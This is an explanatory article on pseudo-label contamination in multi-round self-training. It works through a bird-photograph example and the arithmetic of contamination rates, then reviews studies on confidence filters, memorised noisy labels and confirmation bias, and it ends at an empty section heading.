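# Pseudo-label contamination in multi-round self-training

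## How self-training works, round by round

Self-training is a machine learning method in which a model produces some of the labels that it, or a later model, then learns from. It is a form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a small amount of labelled data with a much larger amount of unlabelled data. People use it to save money, because photographs and sentences are cheap to collect but experts who can label them reliably are expensive. A first model learns from the few labelled examples and labels some of the others. A new model then trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle, called a round, repeats.

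A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigned and that training treats as correct. The term comes from semi-supervised learning, but *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger et al., 2024) extends it to methods that start with no human labels. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, and nothing in the training data distinguishes them from the correct ones. Pseudo-label contamination is the build-up of wrong labels over several rounds in the clean pool, the set of examples that training treats as correctly labelled. If enough wrong labels collect there, a later round can produce a worse model than the round before it.

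### One round, with three photographs

Suppose a birdwatching society wants a program that tells robins, blackbirds and starlings apart. Its members have labelled 300 photographs. These are the seed set, the examples with trusted labels. Another 10,000 photographs are unlabelled.

The round begins with ordinary training on the 300 seed photographs, which produces the teacher model. For each unlabelled photograph, the teacher returns three probabilities, one per species, which add up to one. The species with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the confidence score. An admission filter then selects which predictions to use as labels. The simplest filter is a fixed threshold, here 0.95.

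One photograph shows a robin on a fence post. The teacher gives robin 0.98, and the photograph enters the clean pool with the right label. Another shows a young starling, which is plain brown, much like a female blackbird. The seed set contains no young starlings, and the teacher gives blackbird 0.96, so the photograph enters the pool labelled as a blackbird. The last shows a blurred bird in flight, for which the teacher gives starling 0.45, blackbird 0.35 and robin 0.20. The bird is a starling, but 0.45 is below the threshold, so the photograph stays unlabelled. The filter has accepted a wrong label and rejected a right one, which can be expected because it uses only the teacher's confidence.

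A new model, the student, now trains on the seed set and the admitted photographs together. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey of the field, write the quantity that the student minimises as

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ell(h(x),y)\;+\;\frac{\gamma}{|P|}\sum_{(x,\tilde y)\in P}\ell(h(x),\tilde y)\;+\;\lambda\lVert h\rVert^2$$

Here *S* is the seed set of *m* examples, *P* is the set of pseudo-labelled examples, *h* is the student, and the loss ℓ is large when the student's output disagrees with the label. The number γ sets how much the pseudo-labels count as a group, and the last term discourages needlessly complicated models. The robin and the young starling are both in the second sum, with equal weight. The formula doesn't account for whether a pseudo-label is true, so it would penalise a student for correctly recognising the young starling.

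The student then becomes the teacher of the second round and labels what remains. Having trained on thousands of extra pictures, it may well recognise the blurred photograph this time. It may also admit more young starlings as blackbirds, because it learned from the first one. In Amini and colleagues' version, the rounds end when no unlabelled examples are left or when no prediction passes the filter. *TransMatch* (2025) applies the same loop to images of defects in laser-based 3D printing. Images with confident predictions join the training set, a new network trains on it, and that network predicts labels for the remaining images again.

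The threshold is hard to choose. A low one admits more examples but also more mistakes. A very high one, as Amini and colleagues point out, relies heavily on a confidence score that a small seed set may have biased, and the best value may change from round to round. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) used 0.95 on most of their datasets in *FixMatch*, an image-classification method. Thresholds do not carry over easily between tasks, since a probability of 0.3 is close to chance with three classes but far above it with a thousand.

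### Early results, 1965 to 2019

Self-training is about as old as machine pattern recognition. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown, fixed pattern appearing at random moments in a noisy signal. When a teacher told it when the pattern was present, the machine converged to the best possible detector. Scudder then removed the teacher and let the machine use its own output instead. This version never converged to the best detector, however long it ran, but Scudder judged that it would perform almost as well in any practical case. Both points have held up as a fair description of self-training.

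Thirty years later, Yarowsky (1995) applied the method to language in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*. The task was to decide which meaning an ambiguous word has in a given sentence. One test word was "plant", which occurred 7,538 times in a large body of text. Yarowsky used the 82 occurrences near the word "life" as seeds for the living thing and the 106 near "manufacturing" as seeds for the factory, without labelling any by hand. The other 98% started unlabelled. A simple classifier learned from the seeds which other neighbouring words go with each meaning, labelled the occurrences it could decide with a probability above a threshold, and trained again on the larger set.

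Across twelve words, this procedure averaged 95.5% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for the same classifier trained on hand-labelled examples. It reached 96.5% when it also used the fact that a word nearly always keeps one meaning throughout a document, a clue the hand-trained version did not have. One run did far worse than these averages because the loop amplified whatever it started with. For the word "sake" (a benefit or a drink), starting from only two seed words gave 59.6% accuracy, when always guessing the more common meaning would have given 82.8%. Starting from dictionary definitions gave 95.8% for the same word.

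*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues at Google, 2019) did the most to show how much repeated rounds can gain on a large scale. The team started with about 1.3 million labelled images from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, and another 300 million images that they treated as unlabelled. From the unlabelled set, they kept images whose predicted category had a confidence above 0.3, mainly to remove pictures that belonged to none of the categories. Their largest network scored 85.5% when trained on the labelled images alone, then 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4% after one, two and three rounds of self-training.

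Most of the gain came in the first round. Between the first and second rounds the team changed only the teacher, so the half-point gain there is a fair measure of what repetition added. The last 0.3 points are harder to attribute to repetition, because in the third round the team also doubled the ratio of pseudo-labelled to labelled images in each training batch, from 14:1 to 28:1.

The "noise" in the method's name refers to disturbances that the team applied to the student while it trained, such as distorted images and randomly disabled parts of the network, not to wrong labels. These disturbances matter because a student that only reproduces its teacher's predictions has learned nothing new. Amini and colleagues similarly explain that classical self-training admits only a portion of the data at a time because a model that labelled everything at once and trained on the result would end up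 performing like the first one. An experiment by Xie and colleagues is consistent with this. A mid-sized network scored 83.3% when trained on labelled images alone. After one round with 1.3 million unlabelled images, it scored 83.9% with the disturbances and 83.2% without them. With a hundred times as many unlabelled images, even the student trained without disturbances improved slightly, from 84.0% to 84.3%.

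Those figures are out of date, but the loop is still used, now for more rounds. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports label accuracy for up to twelve rounds.

### Hard and soft labels

A hard pseudo-label records only the teacher's most likely class, while a soft pseudo-label keeps the teacher's probability for every class. The hard label for the blurred bird in flight would be starling. The soft label would be 0.45 starling, 0.35 blackbird and 0.20 robin, and the student would learn to be about as unsure as the teacher was.

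Xie and colleagues compared hard and soft labels with a small network, sorting unlabelled images into bands by confidence and training a separate student on each band. Both kinds of label helped considerably in the high-confidence bands. In the low-confidence bands, hard labels could damage the student, while soft labels did not. With a larger teacher, hard labels did as well or slightly better, and the team concluded that the choice may depend on the case. Soft labels offer little protection against confident mistakes; the young starling's soft label, for example, would still give blackbird a probability of 0.96.

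### Keeping the pool or rebuilding it

Versions of self-training also differ in what they do with an example after admitting it. In the standard algorithm of Amini and colleagues, the pool is cumulative. An admitted example permanently leaves the unlabelled set and keeps its label, so the young starling stays labelled as a blackbird until the end of the run.

Yarowsky's pool, by contrast, kept an example only as long as its label's probability remained above the threshold. Otherwise, the example went back to the unlabelled set and could later receive another label. Yarowsky reported that this typically corrected early mistakes, but that some strong clues could become entrenched as indicators of the wrong meaning. A rebuilt pool drops a wrong label only if the new model assigns it a lower probability than the old one did, and training on a label tends to raise that probability.

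Abney (2004), in *Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm*, formalised the distinction and added an intermediate version. In the original algorithm, as Abney describes it, every round relabels everything except the seeds, whose labels are "indelible", and any other example may lose its label. In the modified version, an example's label may change but is never removed. Abney also dropped the threshold, so the model labels any example for which it even slightly prefers one label. With these changes, Abney proved that every round lowers a quantity combining the number of unlabelled examples with the distance between the model's predictions and the labels, provided that the underlying classifier fits its current labels better each time it trains. The procedure therefore converges. But only the seeds tie that quantity to the true labels, so it can keep falling while the pool fills with mistakes that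 the model and its labels agree on.

At the far end of the range, FixMatch stores no pool of pseudo-labels. At every training step, it computes new ones from the current model and uses only those with confidence above the threshold. A wrong label therefore doesn't stay in the data permanently, but the model keeps whatever it learned from it.

### Starting the student afresh

The student can start from scratch or from the teacher's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Starting from the teacher's parameters takes less compute, but Xie and colleagues found that it could keep the student from improving on the teacher. With a teacher at 86.4% accuracy, a student that started from the teacher's parameters got back to 86.4% halfway through its training and stayed there, while one that started from scratch reached 86.9%. For a much smaller network the difference nearly vanished,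 at 77.8% against 77.9%. In *Curriculum Labeling*, Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues (2021) reset the parameters before every round and consider this one of the two main reasons for their method's good results.

However, a restart resets the network but not the pseudo-labels. *SemiSAM-O1* (2026), a method for outlining structures in medical images, re-initialises its model each round, but its errors in certain regions still persisted from round to round because the pseudo-labels carried them over.

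### Sorting labels that already exist

An algorithm can also build a clean pool without any unlabelled data. Large image collections often come with labels from search engines, social-media tags or a single hurried annotator. Every example has a label, but some labels are wrong and nobody knows which. The algorithm therefore has to select which existing labels to treat as correct, rather than which new labels to add.

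*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) does this with the loss, which measures disagreement between output and label, as in the formula above. Neural networks tend to learn simple, general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so early in training a correctly labelled photograph usually has a low loss and a mislabelled one a high loss. After a short warm-up on all the data, the method fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses and calculates the probability *w* that each example belongs to the curve with the lower average. Examples with *w* of at least 0.5 count as clean. The rest count as noisy, and the method treats them as unlabelled data, replacing their labels with soft labels guessed from the current predictions. It repeats the division at every epoch (each pass through the data).

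The method changes even the labels on the clean side. It replaces each one with a mixture, *w* times the given label plus (1 − *w*) times the network's own prediction. If a photograph is labelled blackbird, *w* is 0.7, and the network gives blackbird a probability of only 0.1, the mixture puts 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73 on blackbird. A further step sharpens this towards 1, so the given label dominates despite the low probability the network gave it.

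A more recent method in this setting, *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026), updates the corrected labels in every round and uses a small set of verified examples as an anchor, to stop errors from amplifying.

DivideMix has no such anchor. Li and colleagues warn that when a mislabelled photograph is sorted into the clean set, the network trains on its label and begins to memorise it. The loss on that photograph then falls, so it appears more likely to be clean at the next division. To counter this, they train two networks side by side and use each to sort the data for the other, hoping that the two will make different mistakes.

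## How wrong labels enter the clean pool and add up

People use self-training because they lack the true labels, so they can't directly count the wrong labels in the clean pool. Working through the arithmetic still shows how that number changes from round to round and which quantities affect it.

### Counting wrong labels

Let $N_t$ be the number of examples in the pool after round $t$, and $W_t$ the number of those with wrong labels. The contamination rate is $c_t = W_t/N_t$. Suppose the next round admits $n$ examples, of which a share $e$ have wrong labels, and removes $r$ examples, of which $w$ have wrong labels. The share $e$ is the batch error. Then

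$$W_{t+1} = W_t + en - w, \qquad N_{t+1} = N_t + n - r$$

An example that receives a new label counts as removed and then admitted again. If the round removes nothing, dividing one equation by the other gives

$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \frac{n}{N_t+n}\,(e - c_t)$$

The fraction is always positive, so the contamination rate rises exactly when the batch error is higher than the current rate.

For example, a seed set of 1,000 correct labels might be followed by four batches of 1,000 pseudo-labels each, with error rates of 4%, 7%, 12% and 20%.

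| Round | Batch error | Wrong labels admitted | Wrong labels in pool | Pool size | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 4% | 40 | 40 | 2,000 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 7% | 70 | 110 | 3,000 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 12% | 120 | 230 | 4,000 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 20% | 200 | 430 | 5,000 | 8.6% |

By round four, one new label in five is wrong, but the contamination rate is still below 9% because the seed set and the early batches dilute the later ones. The rate can also fall while the number of wrong labels grows. If the fourth batch had an error rate of 5%, the pool would gain 50 wrong labels, but its contamination rate would drop from 5.8% to 5.6%.

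Removing examples lowers the rate only if wrong labels are more common among them than in the whole pool. After round four, discarding 200 examples at random would leave the rate at about 8.6%, while discarding 200 examples, half of them mislabeled, would lower it to 6.9%.

These figures give every label equal weight, but training may not. In the loss formula given earlier, the seed set has a total weight of 1 and the pseudo-labels a total weight of γ. After round four, 430 of the 4,000 pseudo-labels (10.75%) are wrong, so wrong labels carry 0.1075 × γ/(1 + γ) of the total weight. This share is again 8.6% when γ = 4, which weights every example equally, and falls to 5.4% when γ = 1.

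A single contamination rate for the whole pool can also hide where the errors are. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a transformer first learned addition from 2 million correct sums of numbers with up to 10 digits. In each later round, it answered 50,000 new sums with numbers one digit longer than before, then trained on everything collected so far. Without a filter, its accuracy began to fall after a few rounds and then collapsed. If every one of its own answers had been wrong, the pool after ten rounds would have held 500,000 wrong labels out of 2.5 million, a contamination rate of 20% overall but 100% among sums of numbers longer than 10 digits.

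### When contamination raises the next batch error

The example above simply assumed the four batch errors. In self-training they depend on the pool, because each teacher has learned from it. A deliberately simple model, with invented numbers, shows what this feedback can do. Let the next batch error be

$$e_{t+1} = a + b\,c_t$$

Here $a$ is the error that the teacher would make after training on a perfectly clean pool, and $b$ is the number of percentage points that each point of contamination adds. The value of $b$ depends on how readily the model repeats a mistake that it has trained on. Substituting this into the earlier equation gives

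$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \frac{n}{N_t+n}\,\bigl[a - (1-b)\,c_t\bigr]$$

If $b$ is below 1, the contamination rate settles at $a/(1-b)$, where the bracket is zero. With $a$ = 0.04, that level is 8% for $b$ = 0.5 and 40% for $b$ = 0.9. If $b$ is 1 or more, the bracket never reaches zero, and contamination grows until the batch error reaches its maximum.

The table below shows how long this takes. The growing pool starts with 1,000 correct labels and gains 1,000 pseudo-labels per round, as in the four-batch example. The rebuilt pool contains only the latest round's pseudo-labels, so its contamination rate equals the batch error.

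| $b$ | Growing pool, round 4 | Growing pool, round 10 | Rebuilt pool, round 10 | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 5.3% | 8.0% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 4.9% | 7.4% | 26.1% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 5.6% | 9.6% | 100% | saturation |

Each new batch is a smaller share of a growing pool, so after four rounds a loop whose contamination will settle at 8% looks much like one whose contamination will never settle. In this model, rebuilding the pool removes that dilution, and contamination reaches the same eventual level much sooner.

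The four-batch example needs stronger feedback than any row of the table. With $a$ fixed at 0.04, $b$ would have to be 1.5 to produce the second batch error and 2.8 to produce the fourth. But $a$ may also rise, because a filter that admits the most confident predictions tends to take the easy examples first and leave harder ones for later rounds. Batch errors would then increase even if the wrong labels already in the pool did no harm.

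The same problem affects real evidence of feedback. Using a version of the task with the digits reversed, the addition study also plotted the accuracy of each round's self-made labels against the next model's accuracy on sums one digit longer. Most points lay below the diagonal, meaning that the model was less accurate on the longer sums than its training labels had been on the shorter ones. Feedback would produce this pattern, but so could the greater difficulty of longer sums, and the plot doesn't separate the two causes.

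The method in *Compositional Self-Improvement* labels a hard problem by joining the model's answers to its easier parts. For addition, it splits long numbers into blocks, adds each pair of blocks and puts the results side by side, which gives the wrong answer whenever a digit has to be carried from one block to the next. Without a filter, the accuracy of these labels fell from 38.0% in the first round to 3.2% in the eighth. Nearly all the errors came from the joining rule rather than the model, and the rule fails more often as the number of blocks grows.

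The same study shows that a model can improve even while batch error rises. On a task of writing chains of Bash commands (instructions typed into a command line), batch error rose from 9.4% to 16.4% and then 19.4% while the chains grew from two commands to four. But the model's accuracy on six-command chains rose by 21.4 points between the first and third rounds. In each round, the model trained on new chains plus the original single commands, so wrong labels from earlier rounds did not stay in the data.

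### Confident errors on unlabelled examples

Some wrong labels enter the clean pool because the teacher assigns them high confidence, as with the young starling. Raising the threshold keeps out low-confidence mistakes, but not these.

*ProMix* (2022), a method for sorting existing labels, warns about choosing examples by confidence alone. A network can assign an arbitrary label with high confidence and then select that example as clean, which creates "a vicious cycle". ProMix therefore requires the confident prediction to match the label that came with the example. An unlabelled photograph has no such label, so self-training needs another way to check its predictions.

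Without a filter, this route can ruin a model within one round. *Self-Validated Learning for Particle Separation* (2025) compared two ways of training a network to outline individual particles in three-dimensional images. One admitted every pseudo-label, and the other only outlines that had passed a check. For small particles, the unchecked version collapsed in its second round, identifying 6 particles. It later recovered to 248, while the checked version reached 46,795 after three rounds.

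### Mislabelled examples that come to look clean

The other route starts with a wrong label that is already in the data, whether a person or an earlier model put it there. Algorithms such as DivideMix use small-loss selection, which keeps such labels out of the clean pool by excluding labels with high loss. This works only while the network's predictions still differ from the wrong labels.

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, tracked how that disagreement disappears. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, corrupted 40% of the training labels at random and trained a network in the ordinary way. Early on, the network's predictions for the training images matched the true labels more than 80% of the time, although only about 60% of the training labels were correct. It began to overfit around the 60th pass through the data. By the end,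 it had memorised the corrupted labels almost perfectly, and its accuracy on new images had dropped.

*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) uses gradients, the adjustments that each example contributes during training, to explain why a network fits correct labels before wrong ones. At first, correct and wrong labels contribute adjustments of similar size, so if most labels are correct, they outweigh the rest and the network learns the true pattern. Once the network fits the correct labels, their adjustments shrink, and the largest ones come from mislabelled examples whose labels it has not yet fitted. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* relies on the same early phase to start its label correction.

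Memorisation makes a wrong label hard to detect by its loss. Suppose a photograph of a starling is labelled blackbird, and the loss is the usual one, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the label. A network that gives blackbird a probability of 0.10 has a loss of 2.30 on this photograph. A typical correct label with a probability of 0.97 has a loss of 0.03, so a cutoff on the loss can separate the two photographs. After memorising the wrong label, the network may give blackbird 0.95, which lowers the loss to 0.05, and no cutoff will then separate them reliably.

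Even before a network memorises wrong labels, its losses are only a rough guide to which labels are correct. The ProMix team points out that networks learn easy classes sooner, so a correct label in a hard class can have a higher loss than a wrong one in an easy class. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, reports that methods of this kind suffer from accumulated selection errors, especially when the data contain many ambiguous classes.

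Models can memorise pseudo-labels too. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), a model labelled speech recordings for emotion and emphasis over several rounds of self-training. Label quality was most stable with 10 passes through the data per round, and deteriorated on both tasks with 50. In one version of the emphasis task, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. Memorisation is a plausible explanation, since the only change was how long the model trained on each set of labels.

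*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of wrong labels that look clean. It uses CIFAR-100N, a set of 50,000 small photographs in 100 categories. Human annotators labeled the photographs, and 40.2% of the labels are wrong. Networks trained on these labels predicted a "pseudo-target" for every image that could replace its given label. Each image also received a cleanliness score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely its given label is to be correct.

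Among high-scoring images (about 0.65 and above), the pseudo-target was correct for 74.7% and confidently wrong for 19.2%. For the mislabelled images in that group, it matched the wrong label in 99.7% of cases.

The last figure is less surprising than it seems because a label gets a high score largely when the network's prediction agrees with it. When a mislabelled image scores high, the network has therefore almost always predicted the same wrong label. The number of mislabelled images that get high scores matters more. Fan and Li's method, TRACE, improves on the usual score by also checking whether two networks agree and whether an image keeps similar neighbours from one layer of the network to the next. Even so, it gave low scores to only 9,993 of the 20,100 mislabelled images.

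An algorithm that treated all the remaining images as clean would have a pool of 39,534 images, of which 10,107 (25.6%) had wrong labels. That contamination rate is lower than 40.2% but still high. The pseudo-targets would do little to correct these labels. They were correct for 60% of the mislabelled images with low scores, but Fan and Li's counts imply that they were correct for less than 2% of the mislabelled images that escaped detection.

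Fan and Li found a similar pattern in 800 product photographs from Clothing1M, a dataset whose labels come from text on shopping websites. Among images with high scores, the pseudo-target matched the website's label for 93% and a reference label for 80%, and was wrong with high confidence for 15%. The reference labels came from an AI model, GPT-5.6, so these figures depend on its accuracy.

They also examined how memorisation changes a network internally. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels randomly corrupted, they checked whether the network's representation of each mislabelled image was closer to the typical image of its true class or of its wrong one. In the first of the network's four stages, 29.0% were closer to the wrong class, rising to 99.7% in the last stage. Most of the other networks they tried behaved similarly, but for MobileNetV2, a compact design, the last-stage figure was 20.9%.

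The wrong labels in these experiments came from annotators, websites or random corruption, not from an earlier round of self-training. The results therefore show how easily a wrong label can pass as clean, but not how quickly wrong labels accumulate in a pool.

### Label noise, semantic drift and model collapse

Contamination depends on the model and can grow with every round, whereas ordinary label noise is in the data before training starts and its rate stays the same as the model changes. Ordinary noise can become contamination, for example when the model memorises an annotation error and the algorithm then adds that example to its clean pool.

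A self-trained model's errors also tend to differ from simulated label noise because they usually follow a pattern, such as regularly labelling young starlings as blackbirds. Researchers often simulate noise by replacing a fixed share of labels with randomly chosen wrong ones, which leaves a model no pattern to learn. Fan and Li's results suggest that patterned errors are harder to undo. On CIFAR-100 with 50% random noise, TRACE's pseudo-targets were correct for 84.7% of the mislabelled images with low scores. The figure was 60.4% with the annotators' errors, which affected a smaller share of labels in the same collection of images.

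Text bootstrapping, a relative of Yarowsky's method, collects words of a certain kind. It starts from a few seed words, finds phrases that contain them, uses those phrases to find more words, and repeats. One problem with it is semantic drift, which Murphy and Curran describe in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* (2007) as the meaning of the extracted terms moving quickly away from that of the seeds. For instance, a program collecting women's names may add Ruby and Pearl, then pick up phrases about jewellery, and then add other gemstones.

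This kind of drift can begin while every label is still correct. Ruby and Pearl are women's names, so the batch that contains them may have no errors. But they are also gemstones, so using them to search for more names turns up other gemstones. Contamination starts only when "emerald" is added to the list as a name. Mutual exclusion bootstrapping, which Murphy and Curran tested, collects several categories at once and allows each term in only one. If gemstones are one of those categories, an ambiguous word may be placed there instead of among the names.

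Model collapse usually refers to generative models, which produce text or images. When such models train on the output of earlier ones, they can lose the rarer kinds of content and produce less variety with each generation. Their training examples are artificial, whereas in self-training as described here, the photographs or recordings are real and only the labels come from a model. Each label is therefore right or wrong. A contamination rate would have no meaning for a set of generated landscapes, because there is no true answer to compare them with.

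Papers do not use these terms consistently, however. The speech study above describes its falling label quality as "model collapse", but it counts as contamination under the definitions used here, because the recordings were real and the decline was in the labels.

### Two experiments over several rounds

Few older studies tracked both the number and the quality of pseudo-labels through a run. *PIEClass* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) did, training text classifiers from category names alone, with no trusted seed set. A language model predicted the category of every document, and the most confident 10% of its predictions became the first pool. Pools that start this way contain wrong labels from the beginning, and the paper cites a typical range of 15% to 50%.

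The baseline for PIEClass was ordinary self-training with one classifier, which rebuilt the pool each round from its most confident predictions. The limit on the pool's size rose by 20% of the collection each round, and every prediction needed a confidence above 0.95. The full PIEClass method also trained three classifiers by a different method, each on a small random sample of the candidate labels, and kept only the labels on which all four classifiers agreed.

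On Yelp, a dataset of business reviews to classify as positive or negative, the baseline's pool grew in every round while the accuracy of its labels dropped quickly. PIEClass kept label accuracy roughly steady, and its pool barely grew in the last two of five rounds. The final classifier scored 91.2% for the baseline and 95.7% for PIEClass.

A classifier trained only once, on the first pool, had already scored 91.3% on Yelp. Five rounds of ordinary self-training therefore did not improve accuracy, but barely reduced it, even though label accuracy fell. Across all seven datasets, ordinary self-training did better than training once on three and worse on four. The largest gain was from 83.6% to 89.2%, on Amazon product reviews, and the largest loss was from 87.0% to 84.6%, on film reviews.

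Label accuracy could have dropped without feedback, because a growing quota forces the classifier to accept predictions that it would earlier have ranked too low. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller test on news articles by holding the quota at 20% in every round. The classifier's F1 score still fell from 0.847 to 0.815 and then 0.775, before levelling off at 0.780 in the last two rounds. They attribute this to overfitting, since nearly the same documents returned to the pool each time. The levelling-off resembles the feedback model with $b$ below 1, but the test used only one dataset and measured the classifier's performance rather than the accuracy of its labels.

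In an earlier experiment on heart scans, performance rose and then fell. Liu, Desrosiers and colleagues (2021), in *Segmentation with mixed supervision*, trained networks to outline the left ventricle, one of the heart's chambers, in magnetic resonance images. They had three fully outlined scans and 15 with only a few labelled pixels. They measured performance by the Dice score, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where 100 is a perfect match.

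Their starting model had two output branches, which scored 68.3 and 71.5. It outlined the partly labelled scans, and a new network trained on those outlines scored 74.3. Each network then produced the outlines for the next, which started from random parameters. Scores improved at first but soon levelled off and later fell. As with SemiSAM-O1, restarting from random parameters did not stop errors from carrying over, because each network learned from its predecessor's outlines.

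Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to errors that tend to go in one direction. On fully outlined scans, training penalises every deviation from the true outline, so the remaining errors should average out to about zero. On the other scans, only a few pixels are labelled, and training doesn't correct the prediction against the truth anywhere else. If a network tends to draw the chamber too large there, the next one learns the larger outline as correct. This explanation fits the curve, but the team measured the networks' scores on test scans, not the share of wrong pixels in the pseudo-labels, so the accumulation of errors is an inference.

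## Why a model confirms its own mistakes

In self-training, confirmation bias is a model's tendency to grow more certain of its own errors after training on them. The term comes from psychology, where it describes people who favour evidence for what they already believe. A model can grow more certain without any such preference, because training increases its agreement with the labels, some of which are its own mistakes. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on a malware detection method, also calls the problem "self-poisoning".

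### The loop, step by step

Take the young starling to which the teacher gave a blackbird probability of 0.96. The photograph entered the clean pool as a blackbird, and the student now trains on it. A network first computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. With the usual logarithmic loss, training pushes the score of class $k$ in proportion to

$$y_k - p_k$$

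where $p_k$ is the student's current probability for that class and $y_k$ is the label's, here 1 for blackbird and 0 for the other species. If the student starts at 0.60 for blackbird, the push is +0.40. It shrinks as the probability rises but never changes direction, so the student becomes steadily surer of the wrong species. If the pool is rebuilt each round, that higher confidence also helps the photograph pass the filter again.

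The error then spreads because the network uses the same parameters for every photograph. Changes that raise the blackbird score for one plain brown bird tend to raise it for others. Suppose the teacher gave a second young starling a blackbird probability of 0.90, below the 0.95 threshold. In log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the photograph scored 2.20 and the threshold was 2.94. If training on the first photograph raises the second's log-odds by 0.75, the second also enters the pool as a blackbird, and training on it tends to raise the blackbird score for similar birds further.

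The same pull can correct errors. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) examined how a classifier's predictions for handwritten digits changed when a misleading extra feature varied. According to its theory, training pulls all versions of a digit towards the prediction most of them already receive. Some wrong predictions on test images became right, while some right ones became wrong. Self-training therefore depends on the first model being right about most members of each group of similar inputs. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related loop that can arise when training rewards a model for matching its own majority answer.

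### What makes confidence rise

The push $y_k - p_k$ is zero when the label equals the student's own prediction for every class. A model that trains on its exact soft labels has nothing to learn from them, and no reason to become surer. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, make the corresponding argument for language models that train on answers they have sampled. If a model gives answer $y$ the probability $p(y)$ and samples at exactly that rate, the average training adjustment is

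$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)=\sum_y\nabla p(y)=\nabla\sum_y p(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

When a model trains on labels sampled from its own predicted probabilities, the updates from individual labels cancel on average. A systematic rise in confidence must therefore come from some departure from this procedure. Hard labels are one departure, since they replace a predicted probability of, say, 0.96 with 1. Confidence filters are another, since they remove the examples on which the model is unsure.

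Sumit and colleagues tested the effects of two further choices in self-training, which were training on each answer twice and never sampling the least likely words. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, answer 3,000 trivia questions and train on its own answers for five rounds. In the standard version, which made both choices, the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% over four rounds, keeping about 80% of its value each round. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words. Training on each answer only once raised the share kept per round to 94%, and sampling without the cut-off raised it to 86%. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, but the team ran that version only once.

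Accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions barely changed, falling from 57.3% to 56.7%. But on the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. This drop hurts admission filters, which select from the most confident answers. In another single run, training on only the more confident half of each round's answers left an initially calibrated model 4.6 points overconfident, while training on a random half left its calibration almost unchanged.

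### Errors that agree with one another

Systematic errors are more dangerous in this loop than the same number of random ones. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 photographs of starlings, 200 of them young, and 200 of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 80% of the labels are still right in both the young and adult groups. For inputs that a network cannot tell apart, the loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities match the label frequencies. The student therefore gives "starling" a probability of about 0.80 for both groups, and if it relabels the photographs, all 200 errors disappear.

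Now suppose the 200 wrong labels belong to the 200 young starlings, all labelled blackbird. The contamination rate is still 20%, but no young starling in the pool has a correct label to contradict the error. The student learns to label plain brown starlings as blackbirds, and relabelling reproduces every mistake. This corresponds to a high $b$ in the feedback model described earlier. Random errors cancel only partly in practice, because a network that trains for long enough can memorise them one by one, and they can form a majority by chance in a small group.

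Pseudo-labels usually resemble the second case, so *Countering Noisy Labels By Learning From Auxiliary Clean Labels* (2019) classes them as noise that depends on the input.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compares a teacher's systematic errors with random ones in a controlled experiment. The task used science questions that a larger model had already converted into numerical features. The teacher saw only some of the features and the student saw all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes. It often did, and ended up little better than the teacher. When the same number of wrong labels were placed at random instead, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. When random errors were added to the teacher's labels, the student recovered roughly the teacher's accuracy, because it averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones. The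 experiment covered a single round with a deliberately weak teacher, but each round of self-training also trains a model on labels that a model produced.

The structure of the errors also affected how soon the student learned them. In tests on other language tasks, students trained on a weaker model's labels often improved at first and later overfitted to its errors. They overfitted much sooner when the wrong labels all fell on the longest prompts, a pattern that is very easy to learn. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

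Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured the difference. They trained a model that chooses among listed options, such as which department should handle a message, and corrupted some of its 2,818 training labels. Random errors in 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing 20% of the labels with the option most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points, close to the 8.7 points lost with 40% random errors. Khan and Misri explain that "the corrupted rows agree with each other". However, they ran each version only once, and their wrong labels were both more concentrated on one option and more plausible than random ones, so the experiment can't separate those two effects.

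*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) offers some evidence that wrong labels do more harm when they concentrate on one class. Assigning all the wrong labels to a single rival class lowered performance by 13.2 points more than spreading them over several. The model apparently saw labelled examples alongside each question instead of training on them, so the size of the effect may not carry over to self-training. In medical imaging, *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) likewise found that systematic errors in heart outlines harmed a trained network more than random errors did.

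### The CIFAR-10 demonstration

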